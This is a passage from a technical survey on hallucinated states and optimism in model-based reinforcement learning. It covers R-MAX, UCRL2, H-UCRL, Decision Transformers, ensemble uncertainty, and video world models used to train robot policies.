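A path to a missing file is much like an impossible target, because in both cases the model produces something plausible and the agent acts on it without checking that it exists. Shan and colleagues' program, StateMirror, applies a similar remedy by working out what a command requires and checking those requirements before the agent runs it. In a test on 2,508 commands, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught 72% of the hallucinated calls. The best language model they tried as a judge caught 53%, and 69% of its warnings were correct.

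In live runs on 79 tasks, these warnings reduced the agents' running time by 16% and their token use by 12%, but the agents didn't solve more tasks. In this setting, early rejection mainly helped the agents avoid wasted work.

Checking feasibility is easier for StateMirror than for Skipper's evaluator because StateMirror can inspect the actual files. Skipper has no list of reachable states, so its evaluator has to learn from experience. But StateMirror checks only whether a command can work now. A coding agent can often create the missing file or install the missing package and try again, whereas the agent with the sword can never put it down.

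The coding agent also usually gets an error message straight away, while Skipper may walk towards a blocked target for many steps before it gives up. But a language-model agent won't always get such a warning. In the password case there was none, because sending the message worked.

The comparison is weakest on why the agent acts. Skipper compares plans and picks a hallucinated target because its estimated value is high. Neither MIRAGE-Bench nor StateMirror shows that a language model chooses a missing button because it assigns the button a high value. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that training for conversation encourages models to fill gaps with plausible guesses. If so, these agents hallucinate objects and states, but not necessarily reward.

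A closer parallel would be an agent that keeps searching for a button because it expects to finish the task once it finds the button. MIRAGE-Bench classifies this behaviour as incomplete rather than as a hallucination, so its published hallucination rates exclude it.

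## When uncertainty makes an agent take risks

The agents described so far overvalued plans by mistake, but some designers make agents overvalue unfamiliar options on purpose, because an agent that never tries anything new can't discover better options. This optimism can also send a robot into a wall, but in the right conditions the robot learns from the collision and stops hitting the wall. An agent can also be optimistic by accident, if it plans by assuming that things will go well. Such an agent may keep taking a gamble that it loses nine times out of ten, even if its model of the gamble is perfect.

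### Treating the unknown as good

The deliberate version is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives a very simple form of it. The agent starts with a model in which every action gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. Each time it tries an action, it records the reward and the next state. Once it has tried an action often enough in a state, it marks that state-action pair as known and replaces the imaginary outcome with what it has recorded. It always follows the best policy in its current model, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore.

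If the agent's best plan uses only known states and actions, its estimate of that plan is about right. No alternative looks better, even when the agent values the unknown parts as highly as possible, so the plan is close to the best available. If the plan leads somewhere unknown, the agent collects data there, which can happen only a limited number of times before everything is known. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent gets close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of states.

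The number of trials can still be enormous. The proof requires the agent to try an action more than (4NTR/ε)³ times before marking it as known, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps needed for a good policy to show its average reward, R is the highest reward and ε is the error the designer will accept. With ten states, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 64 billion trials.

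The Dyna agents in BorderWorld also started out optimistic, but their model never changed. An R-MAX agent there would have recorded that moving into the border left it where it was, and after enough collisions it would have stopped expecting a reward.

### Upper confidence bounds

R-MAX treats an action as completely unknown until it has been tried the required number of times. Methods based on upper confidence bounds reduce optimism gradually, scoring each option at the top of the range of values that are plausible given the data.

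Suppose the robot's usual route has averaged 5 over many trips, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 5.2. A new route has averaged 3 over two trips, with a range of −1 to 7. The robot takes the new route, because 7 is more than 5.2. If the average stays at 3 and the range narrows to between 2 and 4, the robot goes back to its usual route. A planner that picks the highest of many noisy estimates also favours unfamiliar options, but here the designer chooses the size of the bonus, which shrinks each time the robot tries the route.

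Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to whole models. Their agent, UCRL2, considers every model that is plausible given its data and finds the combination of model and policy with the highest average reward. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, then recalculates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward over T steps falls short of the best policy's by no more than

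34 D S √( A T log(T/δ) )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps the agent needs to travel by the best route between the two states hardest to get between. The total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of T, so the shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.

The diameter D matters because an experiment can take the agent to a bad part of the world, and the agent may need D steps to get back. If there is no way back from some state, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

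### Letting the planner choose the outcome

UCRL2 needs a world small enough for the agent to list every state. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, adapt the idea to simulated robots with continuous movements. They call their method H-UCRL, where the H stands for "hallucinated". The model predicts a next state, μ, along with its epistemic uncertainty, σ. The planner can choose any outcome of the form

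s′ = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η, with η between −1 and 1

to which the model adds the world's ordinary random noise. The setting β controls how wide the range is. The planner treats η as an extra control that it can use without penalty. If the model predicts that a push will move a block 10 cm, give or take 3 cm, the planner can choose the push and also choose that the block moves 13 cm. The robot then carries out the push, and the model learns from how far the block really moves.

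The planner can choose only among outcomes that its epistemic uncertainty allows. It may assume that a door nobody has looked at is real, but not that a latch that sticks on half of all pushes will open this time. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simple approximation that generates several plausible next states at each step and keeps the one with the highest reward.

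Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL on a task where a motor has to swing a pendulum upright. The agent gets a reward only when the pendulum is up and, in some versions, pays a penalty for using the motor. An agent that averages over its uncertainty expects little reward from swinging the pendulum, so it leaves it hanging. Every method solved the task when there was no penalty, but only H-UCRL solved it at the highest penalty. H-UCRL also learned faster than the alternatives on a simulated running robot, whatever the penalty. It had no advantage on two robot-arm tasks where the reward rises steadily as the arm approaches its goal.

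The guarantee for H-UCRL assumes that the true next state almost always falls within the model's predicted range. Curi and colleagues note that neural networks generally don't meet this condition without recalibration. If the robot's model predicts a doorway where there is a wall, and gives that prediction no uncertainty, the planner has no range of outcomes to choose from, so the robot drives into the wall whether or not it plans optimistically. The bound on H-UCRL's total shortfall can also grow exponentially with episode length.

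Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an optimistic agent must overestimate values, but not by so much that its estimates become useless. In their experiments with deep networks, estimation error was the bigger problem.

### Training a world model to expect more reward

A more recent method does without uncertainty estimates. It builds on work by Kumar and Becker in 1982, who were concerned with the false low values that persist because an agent avoids the options they apply to. They proposed choosing the model that maximises

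α × (the best value achievable in the model) + (the average log-probability of the data)

The second term rewards a good fit, and the first favours models in which the agent can do well.

Suppose a latch opens on half of all pushes, the room behind it is worth 10, and α is 0.0001. If every step in the data is a push on this latch, the fitted chance that it opens is barely above 50%. If only one step in a thousand is a push on it, the fitted chance is about 71%. The model is therefore most optimistic where data are scarce, even though the method doesn't measure uncertainty. Unlike H-UCRL, however, it also overestimates how often a truly random latch opens. In the original theory, α shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, which removes this bias.

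Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to large neural networks in *Optimistic World Models*. They train two similar agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, with an added term that makes an imagined transition more probable when it leads to more reward than the agent expected. They keep α constant at 0.0001, so the theory's guarantee doesn't apply, and they acknowledge that a constant is probably too simple.

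The tests covered 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the optimistic version of DreamerV3 averaged 152.68%, against 97.45% for the original. But about 97% of this improvement came from two games. The average score rose from 24,954 to 91,717 in *Up N Down* and from 8,320 to 16,816 in *Krull*. The median run in *Krull* was worse with optimism, so the higher average there depends on a few very good runs. Optimistic DreamerV3 had the higher average in 14 games and the lower in 11, with one tie. With optimism, STORM improved only from 75.90% to 80.68%.

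The evidence is better for tasks where rewards are rare, which is where exploration should matter most. In the detective game *Private Eye*, the average score rose from 894 to 1,676, and it also nearly doubled in a longer run of 40 million samples. The human score is 69,571. Optimism also helped on two simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, but performance on one of them collapsed when Mete and colleagues raised α to 0.1.

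### When optimism corrects itself

An optimistic agent finds out it is wrong only if it can try the option, survives a failure and updates its model. The robot can meet all three conditions in the phantom doorway example. It drives at the wall, survives the slow collision and records that there is no way through. It loses the reward of 5 it would have earned on its usual route, and takes that route from then on.

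Trying the doorway can be a good experiment even if the door is unlikely to exist. Suppose the robot will make n trips, and the chance of a real door is p. The robot earns 10 instead of 5 on every trip if there is a door, and loses 5 once if there is a wall. Trying the doorway on the first trip is worthwhile if p is more than 1/(n + 1), so with 99 trips a 1% chance is enough to break even.

The calculation changes if the model doesn't update. An offline agent can't try the doorway during training, and if its policy is fixed once it is deployed, it will hit the wall on every trip.

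If the wall were instead a drop that destroys the robot, a failed attempt would end all the later trips too. The robot would then be choosing between a chance p of earning 10n and a certain 5n, so it should try the doorway only if p is more than 50%, however many trips it has left. An R-MAX agent assumes the best about every unknown action, so it doesn't make this comparison. It would drive over the edge and be destroyed before it could record the result.

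Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that if one wrong action can leave an agent somewhere bad permanently, no agent without prior knowledge can be expected to choose correctly the first time. They therefore regard their results as mainly of interest in worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other. Jaksch and colleagues require a finite diameter for the same reason. The experiments with H-UCRL and Optimistic World Models avoid permanent failures because a simulation can be restarted.

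*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines exploration when mistakes can't be undone. It considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep testing alternatives, because any of them might turn out to be better. Unless the environment offers nearly the maximum reward forever, every conceivable event will eventually either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. Since one such event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

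This is consistent with the guarantee of optimality, because a robot at the bottom of the drop is acting optimally if nothing it does can make any difference. The theorem doesn't give a time by which the disaster happens, and it doesn't cover an agent whose designer has ruled out some environments in advance. But it does show that the proofs' requirement that an agent can recover from its mistakes is more than a technicality.

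### Planning as if things had gone well

Accidental optimism can arise even when the agent knows the probability of every outcome. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a framework that treats planning as probabilistic inference. Each step has an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether it was a success, and the probability of success is proportional to eʳ, where r is the reward. The agent assumes that every step was a success and infers which actions it would then have taken. This lets designers use the many existing inference methods to choose actions.

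In a deterministic world this works well, because the most rewarding sequence of actions is also the most probable one given success. If outcomes are random, the inferred value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r + log E[ exp V(s′) ]

instead of r + E[V(s′)], where E is the average over possible next states. A very good outcome dominates this formula even if it is unlikely.

Suppose the robot can have a sure 3 or a 10% chance of 10, with nothing if it loses. The expected values are 3 and 1. The formula still gives 3 for the sure option, but for the gamble it gives

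log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰) ≈ 7.70

If the robot starts with no preference between the two, it will choose the gamble about 99% of the time.

It does so because it has inferred its luck along with its actions. Given that things went well, the chance that the gamble paid off is

0.1 × e¹⁰ / (0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.9996

Levine explains that the agent in effect has some control over the world's dynamics, but is penalized for departing from the true probabilities. In this example, the penalty for treating a 10% chance as almost certain is about log 10, or 2.30, which reduces the prize of 10 to 7.70.

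This penalty grows very slowly as the odds get worse. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, the gamble is worth 0.01 on average, but the formula gives about 3.14, which is still more than the guaranteed 3. Losses also have little effect. If a loss in the original gamble gives a reward of −100 instead of 0, the expected value falls to −89, but the formula still gives 7.70.

The scale of the rewards also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a temperature, τ, which replaces the log term with τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)]. For the same gamble, this gives:

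| Temperature τ | Value of the gamble | Believed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.77 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 7.70 | 99.96% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 23% |
| 100 | 1.05 | 11% |

The sure option is worth 3 at every temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the agent more reckless here, although a designer might do it to make the agent pursue reward more consistently. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect on its choices as dividing the temperature by ten.

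Experience can't correct this kind of optimism. The robot can try the gamble repeatedly, survive the losses and keep updating its model. It will lose nine times out of ten, which confirms the 10% chance of winning already in its model, so the formula will still give 7.70. Upper confidence bounds fall as data accumulate because they depend on what the agent doesn't know, but here the agent has nothing left to learn about the gamble.

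### Holding the dynamics fixed

The standard fix is to let the agent infer its actions but not its luck. The transition probabilities stay the same whether or not the agent supposes that it succeeded. Levine shows that the value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = r + E[ V(s′) ]

which puts the gamble back at 1. At a temperature of 1 the robot still gambles about 12% of the time, because the framework makes its choices partly random. Lowering the temperature now makes the robot gamble less.

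This is no longer exact inference, since the agent ignores what success would imply about the world. Levine justifies it as an approximation that considers only explanations with the true dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the original formula's optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature", though one could defend the formula as expressing a taste for risk.

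In practice, the dynamics that the designer holds fixed come from a learned model. If that model contains a doorway that does not exist, holding the dynamics fixed does not remove it. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues that an agent has to learn about the world and control it at the same time, and proposes a form of inference that adjusts how optimistic the agent is about each state and action.

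### Asking for a high return

The same error appears in agents without an explicit planner. A Decision Transformer learns from logged episodes to predict the next action, given what has happened so far and the total reward, or return, that followed. To use it, the designer specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts.

Suppose the logs contain the sure 3 and the gamble equally often. Every episode with a return of 10 came from the gamble, so an agent asked for 10 will always gamble, and its return will average 1. An agent asked for 3 will always take the sure option and get 3.

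Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on a game where one action always pays 1 and another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. An agent given a target return of 1 gambles a third of the time, because a third of the episodes with that return are lucky gambles, and it averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because lucky gambles remain the same share of those episodes. A Decision Transformer averaged at most −0.02 for any target return, while a method that learned action values got the full 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games, and increasing the data twentyfold to five million steps made no difference.

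They also prove that, for such an agent to reliably deliver what the designer asks for, knowing that the requested outcome occurred must not change the probabilities of the world's random events. Their method, ESPER, therefore groups episodes by the agent's behaviour, independently of luck, and labels each with its group's average return. Winning and losing gambles both get the label −2.5, so a request for a return of 1 leads only to the safe action. ESPER got the full 1 in the gambling game and won 81% of the time in *2048*. However, it needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

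*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a more dangerous case. An agent drives a simulated car behind another car, which brakes hard at the last moment in half of the trials and speeds away in the other half. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it travels, and a crash reduces its reward by 100.

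| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best logged controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| SPLT, their own method | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the logs | 78.6 | 100% |

When conditioned on the highest return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. The highest returns in the data came from trials in which that car hadn't braked, so the agent drove as if the car never would.

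A planner with a world model can make the same mistake. The Trajectory Transformer searches imagined sequences of states and actions for a high return. With a more aggressive search, it crashed in about 8% of trials because it sometimes picked a future in which both cars kept going at full speed. That future was realistic, but the search treated the other driver's behaviour as something it could choose. SPLT uses separate models for the car's own behaviour and the world's response, and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best.

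The advantage was smaller in a more realistic driving simulator. In a town that the agents hadn't trained on, SPLT completed 96.3% of routes and the Decision Transformer with the highest requested return completed 92.0%, with a wide spread between runs. Simple imitation of the logged drivers reached 95.3%. Implicit Q-Learning, which learns action values from the logs instead of taking a requested return as input, did best at 99.0%.

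### When it is safe to imitate success

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) later clarified when conditioning on a good outcome goes wrong. Requesting a higher return generally improved performance within a reasonable range, but extreme requests could make it worse. The paper's method learns from the data which return to request.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes these failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designer wants to maximise. Suppose again that the logs contain the sure 3 and the gamble equally often. If only a return of 10 counts as success, an agent that imitates successful episodes will always gamble. If instead each episode counts as a success with probability equal to a tenth of its return, the sure option succeeds 30% of the time and the gamble 10%. The agent then takes the sure option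 75% of the time, and its average reward is 2.5, up from 2 in the logs.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the new probability of an action is

π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where π is the policy that produced the data, Q is the chance of success after the action and V is the overall chance of success. As *Learning from Failures* (2026) shows, each action gains or loses probability according to its true chance of success, so rare luck gets only the weight it deserves. Control as inference goes wrong in the earlier example because its probability of success grows exponentially with reward. A reward of 10 is about 1,100 times as likely to count as a success as a reward of 3, which far outweighs the gamble's one-in-ten odds.

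When the definition of success matches the designer's aim, the main weakness is that the agent is too cautious. If one door opens on 51% of attempts and another on 50%, each round of imitation multiplies the odds of choosing the better door by only 1.02. Starting from equal odds, the agent would need about 35 rounds, each with fresh data, to choose the better door twice as often as the other.

The improvement also depends on the successes being real. If the agent imitates successful episodes generated by its own world model, a trip through the phantom doorway counts as a success.

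## Detecting where a model should not be trusted

An agent could discount an imagined trip through the phantom doorway if it had some sign that the model is less reliable there than in the familiar corridor. A single prediction rarely provides that sign. Some networks predict a range around the most likely outcome, but they learn the width of that range from the training data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that the width is arbitrary for unfamiliar inputs. Most detection methods therefore make several predictions of the same step and measure how much they differ.

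### Measuring disagreement

To build an ensemble, the designer trains several networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights. Often each network also gets its own version of the data. Chua and colleagues train each of five networks on a bootstrap sample of N steps, drawn at random from the N recorded ones with repeats allowed. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the recorded steps.

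Suppose five networks predict how far the robot will move if it drives forward one metre. In the corridor they predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres. At the phantom doorway, three predict 1 metre and two predict 0. A common measure of disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

u(s, a) = Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² / (K − 1)

K is the number of networks, fₖ is network k's prediction, and f̄ is the average prediction. Here u is 0.00025 in the corridor and 0.3 at the doorway.

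Disagreement between the networks tends to grow away from the data because training pulls them towards the same answers only where there are recorded steps. Elsewhere, their predictions depend on their starting weights and on which steps each one was trained on. For example, if two straight lines cross in the middle of the data and their slopes differ by 0.1, they are 0.1 apart one unit from the crossing and 1 apart ten units from it. Neural networks are less regular than straight lines, so their disagreement is not guaranteed to grow with distance.

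Ensembles can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For the latch that sticks on half of all pushes, all five networks should learn that it opens half the time. Their predicted probabilities then agree, and u is close to zero even though the outcome is random.

### PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO

Chua and colleagues used their ensemble in a decision-time planner called PETS. For each candidate sequence of actions, PETS simulates many copies of the robot, using one network at a time to predict how each copy moves. Depending on the version, a copy either keeps the same network for the whole rollout or switches to a random one at every step. PETS then ranks the sequences by predicted reward, averaged over the copies.

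PETS averages the scores across its networks, which reduces the effect of a mistake that only one network makes but doesn't penalise disagreement. If one network in five predicts the doorway, the plan scores 2 on average and the robot takes its usual route, worth 5. If three predict it, the plan scores 6 and the robot drives into the wall. Still, on a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth of the samples that SAC used, and 1/125 of those used by another method without a world model.

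*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) describes ME-TRPO, which trains a policy on imagined data from an ensemble of models. When a single model replaced the ensemble in a test on a simulated swimming robot, predicted performance had risen by the end of each round of policy training, but real performance had fallen. Training the ensemble is slow, however, and took up most of the roughly 100 hours needed for a run with a simulated humanoid on one graphics processor.

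MBPO, which followed in 2019, combines an ensemble with short rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited, and *CostNet* (2022) gives the usual length as 1 to 15 steps, so errors have only a few steps in which to compound. The agent can still practise the 900th step of a task by starting from a real state recorded near that point. But short rollouts don't protect the robot from the doorway, because a rollout can start at the fork, which is a real state, and reach the doorway in one step.

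### Stopping a rollout early

Several later methods end each rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, so rollouts can be long in the corridor and short near the doorway. The threshold is hard to choose.

MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), uses a threshold to limit how uncertain the model's predictions can be later in a rollout. To set the threshold, it starts many rollouts from real states and measures the model's uncertainty after one step. It bases the threshold on a chosen quantile of these measurements, averaged over all the rounds so far.

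*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) ends a rollout when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, which is based on its uncertainty on the training data, and sets no maximum rollout length. At the most permissive setting, a rollout continues until the model is more uncertain than it is anywhere in the dataset.

A stricter rule uses the largest distance between any two networks' predictions, so one outlying prediction can end a rollout. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a simulated arm that must reach a target. Without the rule, the new planner did worse than the MBPO policy it was meant to improve.

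Truncation can also help while the model itself is learning. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the model trains on sequences of its own predictions, and each batch of sequences stops once its average uncertainty reaches a threshold. The threshold is the model's typical uncertainty when predicting a chosen number of steps ahead, measured at the end of a warm-up period. Because the rule uses an average, one badly hallucinated sequence in a batch of good ones may not trigger it.

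All of these thresholds compare the model's uncertainty in one place with its uncertainty elsewhere, and none of them limits the actual error. If the dataset includes a region that the model has barely learned, a threshold based on the maximum uncertainty in the dataset will accept equally poor predictions elsewhere.

### When every network makes the same mistake

The more serious weakness is that an ensemble can be wrong without disagreeing. Suppose each network's prediction is

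fₖ = truth + c + dₖ

where c is an error that all the networks share and dₖ is the part peculiar to network k. The average prediction also contains c, so when the program subtracts the average from each prediction, c cancels. The measure u depends only on the individual errors. If all five networks move the robot a full metre through a wall, and their individual errors are about 2 centimetres, u is about as small as it was in the corridor.

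Adding networks to an ensemble averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each of five networks has a 20% chance of predicting a doorway that does not exist. If their mistakes are independent, all five will predict it about 0.03% of the time. If their mistakes have a single cause, all of them will predict it 20% of the time, even in an ensemble of 50.

The cause may be shared data, as with the door-coloured surfaces in the robot's logs, or shared architecture, as with the straight lines that Bastani and colleagues fitted to their treatment data.

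In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble in a driving simulator with and without separate bootstrap samples. The agents performed about equally well, according to the researchers because random starting weights and training order already made the networks diverse enough. Five networks worked better than three, but seven or ten added little. These comparisons measured how well the agents drove, not how many errors all the networks shared.

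### Hallucination in a video world model

Training five copies of a large video generator takes a lot of computation, so some researchers look for warning signs inside a single model. Hansen and Wang did this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with actions and rewards, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks.

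The model works in stages. An encoder compresses each image into a code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Hansen and Wang describe a different kind of hallucination for each part of this process:

- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current image. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may reproduce the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
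- In *action-marginalised* hallucination, the dynamics model ignores the action. The video looks plausible, but it would look much the same whatever the agent did.
- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, a rollout comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in the game of Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Perceptual hallucination is a problem for a planner because it occurs before planning starts. Even if the model predicts every step perfectly, the planner could still plot a route through the wrong maze.

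Hansen and Wang compute three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. The round-trip residual is

‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

where ẑ is the predicted code. The program turns the code into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from where it started. Codes for strange images tend not to survive the trip. Flow instability uses the fact that the model produces each prediction by removing noise over several steps. It measures how much the predicted result still moves between steps in the second half of that process. For inter-seed variance, the program repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures the spread.

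The researchers use variance between seeds to measure epistemic uncertainty, but this variance must also reflect some randomness in the world. Even a perfect model of the sticking latch would predict that the door opens with some seeds and not with others.

All three signals rise when a lot is happening on screen, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by the average amount of motion in the task. They then compared the signals with actual errors on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each signal's rank correlation with error had a strength of about 0.80, where 1 would mean that the signal ranked the sequences perfectly by error.

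Part of that correlation may come from motion. The researchers scored each rollout by how much more accurate it was than repeating the last real frame. In a nearly still scene, the repeated frame is hard to beat, which tends to lower the score, and dividing by the small amount of motion makes the signal larger. A second test supports this suspicion. It measured how well each signal identified the tasks on which the model failed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

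| Predictor | Tasks where the model ignored actions | Tasks where rollouts diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals clearly beat motion alone at finding ignored actions, but they hardly beat it at finding diverging rollouts.

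### Is hallucination mainly a lack of data?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. In their training data, the 20 largest tasks had 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest had 0.7%. When they continued training with every task equally represented, the squared error of rollouts fell by roughly 18% (0.88 decibels). The extra training doesn't seem to explain this improvement, because the same amount of further training with the old sampling did not make the encoder and decoder more accurate.

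They also adapted the model to ten new tasks, using 50 real trajectories for each. To collect data where the model was likely to be wrong, an agent imagined several trajectories and carried out the one with the highest round-trip residual. They then planned with the adapted model and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Data used for adaptation | Planning score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
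| The agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to find hallucinations | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of the above combined | 0.390 |

A random policy scored 0.118. Targeted data collection scored within about 10% of expert data, although each score is based on only three episodes per task.

These results also complicate the claim. Recordings in which the agent did nothing raised the accuracy of the reconstructed images on new tasks from about 17 to 35 decibels, a more than 50-fold reduction in squared error, yet planning got worse. The number of training frames for a task barely predicted where the model would fail. "Coverage" therefore has to mean covering the situations and actions that matter for the task, which is harder to measure in advance than hours of video.

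Some hallucinations have causes other than poor data. The Mini-Golf model that Talvitie studied produced stray pixels because its patches were too small to show the wall, and more data wouldn't have fixed this. Hansen and Wang varied the data much more than the design, and used only one dynamics architecture at one size, so their experiments don't show whether data or design matters more. The experiments do show that better data removes a lot of hallucination in simulated tasks, but Hansen and Wang leave open whether this holds for much larger models or real robots.

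### Robot policies trained on generated video

Some recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Trial and error could improve them, but real trials are slow and can break things, so several groups train them in a video world model instead. A separate network classifies the generated images as showing success or failure. If the video shows a firm grasp where the real gripper would have slipped, the vision-language-action model is rewarded for a movement that would have failed on the real robot.

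*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem without measuring uncertainty. Its world model is a video generator with about 5 billion parameters. The model always receives the first frame of the episode along with recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some rollouts start from recorded states close to where the original policy tends to fail, so the model doesn't have to generate everything that came before. After a first phase of training, the researchers run the improved policy in the real environment (or the simulator standing in for it) and use the new recordings to retrain the world model.

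On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the method raised the average success rate of policies that had seen one demonstration per task from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that also trained on generated video reached 50.9%, and direct practice with the same 2,500 real trajectories reached 44.6%. Success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on three tasks with a physical Franka arm, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on three other tasks with a less precise arm.

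An ablation on two groups of LIBERO tasks gives some of the best evidence about which data matters:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 trajectories from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |
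| The same data, but all rollouts start at the beginning | 79.7% |

A thousand more trajectories from the original policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand from the improved policy added 6.7. Before the retraining, success in the generated video could keep rising while real success lagged behind, but afterwards the two were closer. This fits the coverage explanation if coverage is measured over the places the current policy goes.

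*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to longer tasks, including a four-stage one in which a robot packages a phone. The original policy succeeded 30% of the time. If the stages were equally difficult, only about 41% of attempts from the beginning would reach the last stage, and only after a long stretch of generated video. *WoVR+* instead starts a quarter of the rollouts at each stage, from recorded states, and rewards only the completion of that stage. The success rate rose to 75%.

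The way a policy explores can also degrade the world model's predictions. Independent random changes to successive movements made the robot jitter, so WoVR+ applies the same random change to a whole short sequence of movements.

### Scoring the hallucination

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit hallucination score to the WoVR design. The method has the world model generate video for recorded actions, then compares each eight-frame clip with what really happened. It rates the clip on visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality, scales each rating to between 0 and 1, and subtracts the average from 1. A network then learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the actions, the current image and the first image of the episode, so it can score imagined clips that have no real outcome to compare with.

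As a check, people labelled 50 clips and judged 18 to be hallucinated. The network scored 0.94 on the same scale from chance (0.5) to perfect (1), with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.99. Image quality alone scored 0.31, which is worse than chance, even though it makes up a quarter of the score that the network learns to predict. In this small sample, the better-looking clips were more often hallucinated.

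During policy training, the reward R for a clip with hallucination score H becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

This method scales the reward down, whereas other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from it. With α = 0.3, a success with a score of 0.8 still earns 0.76, and a failure earns 0. A hallucinated success therefore still earns much more than a correctly predicted failure.

The next step in training weakens the correction further. The algorithm compares a group of attempts by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the spread, which cancels any factor common to all of them. If every success in the group is equally hallucinated, the policy update is the same as with no correction. The score affects the update when some successes look more reliable than others.

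On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version without the hallucination score, which is also the researchers' rerun of WoVR, reached 60.9%. Adding the score raised success by 8.0 points on one group and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third. With α = 1, the third group reached 66.2%, which is better than without the score, but the researchers had to test the resulting policies to learn this.

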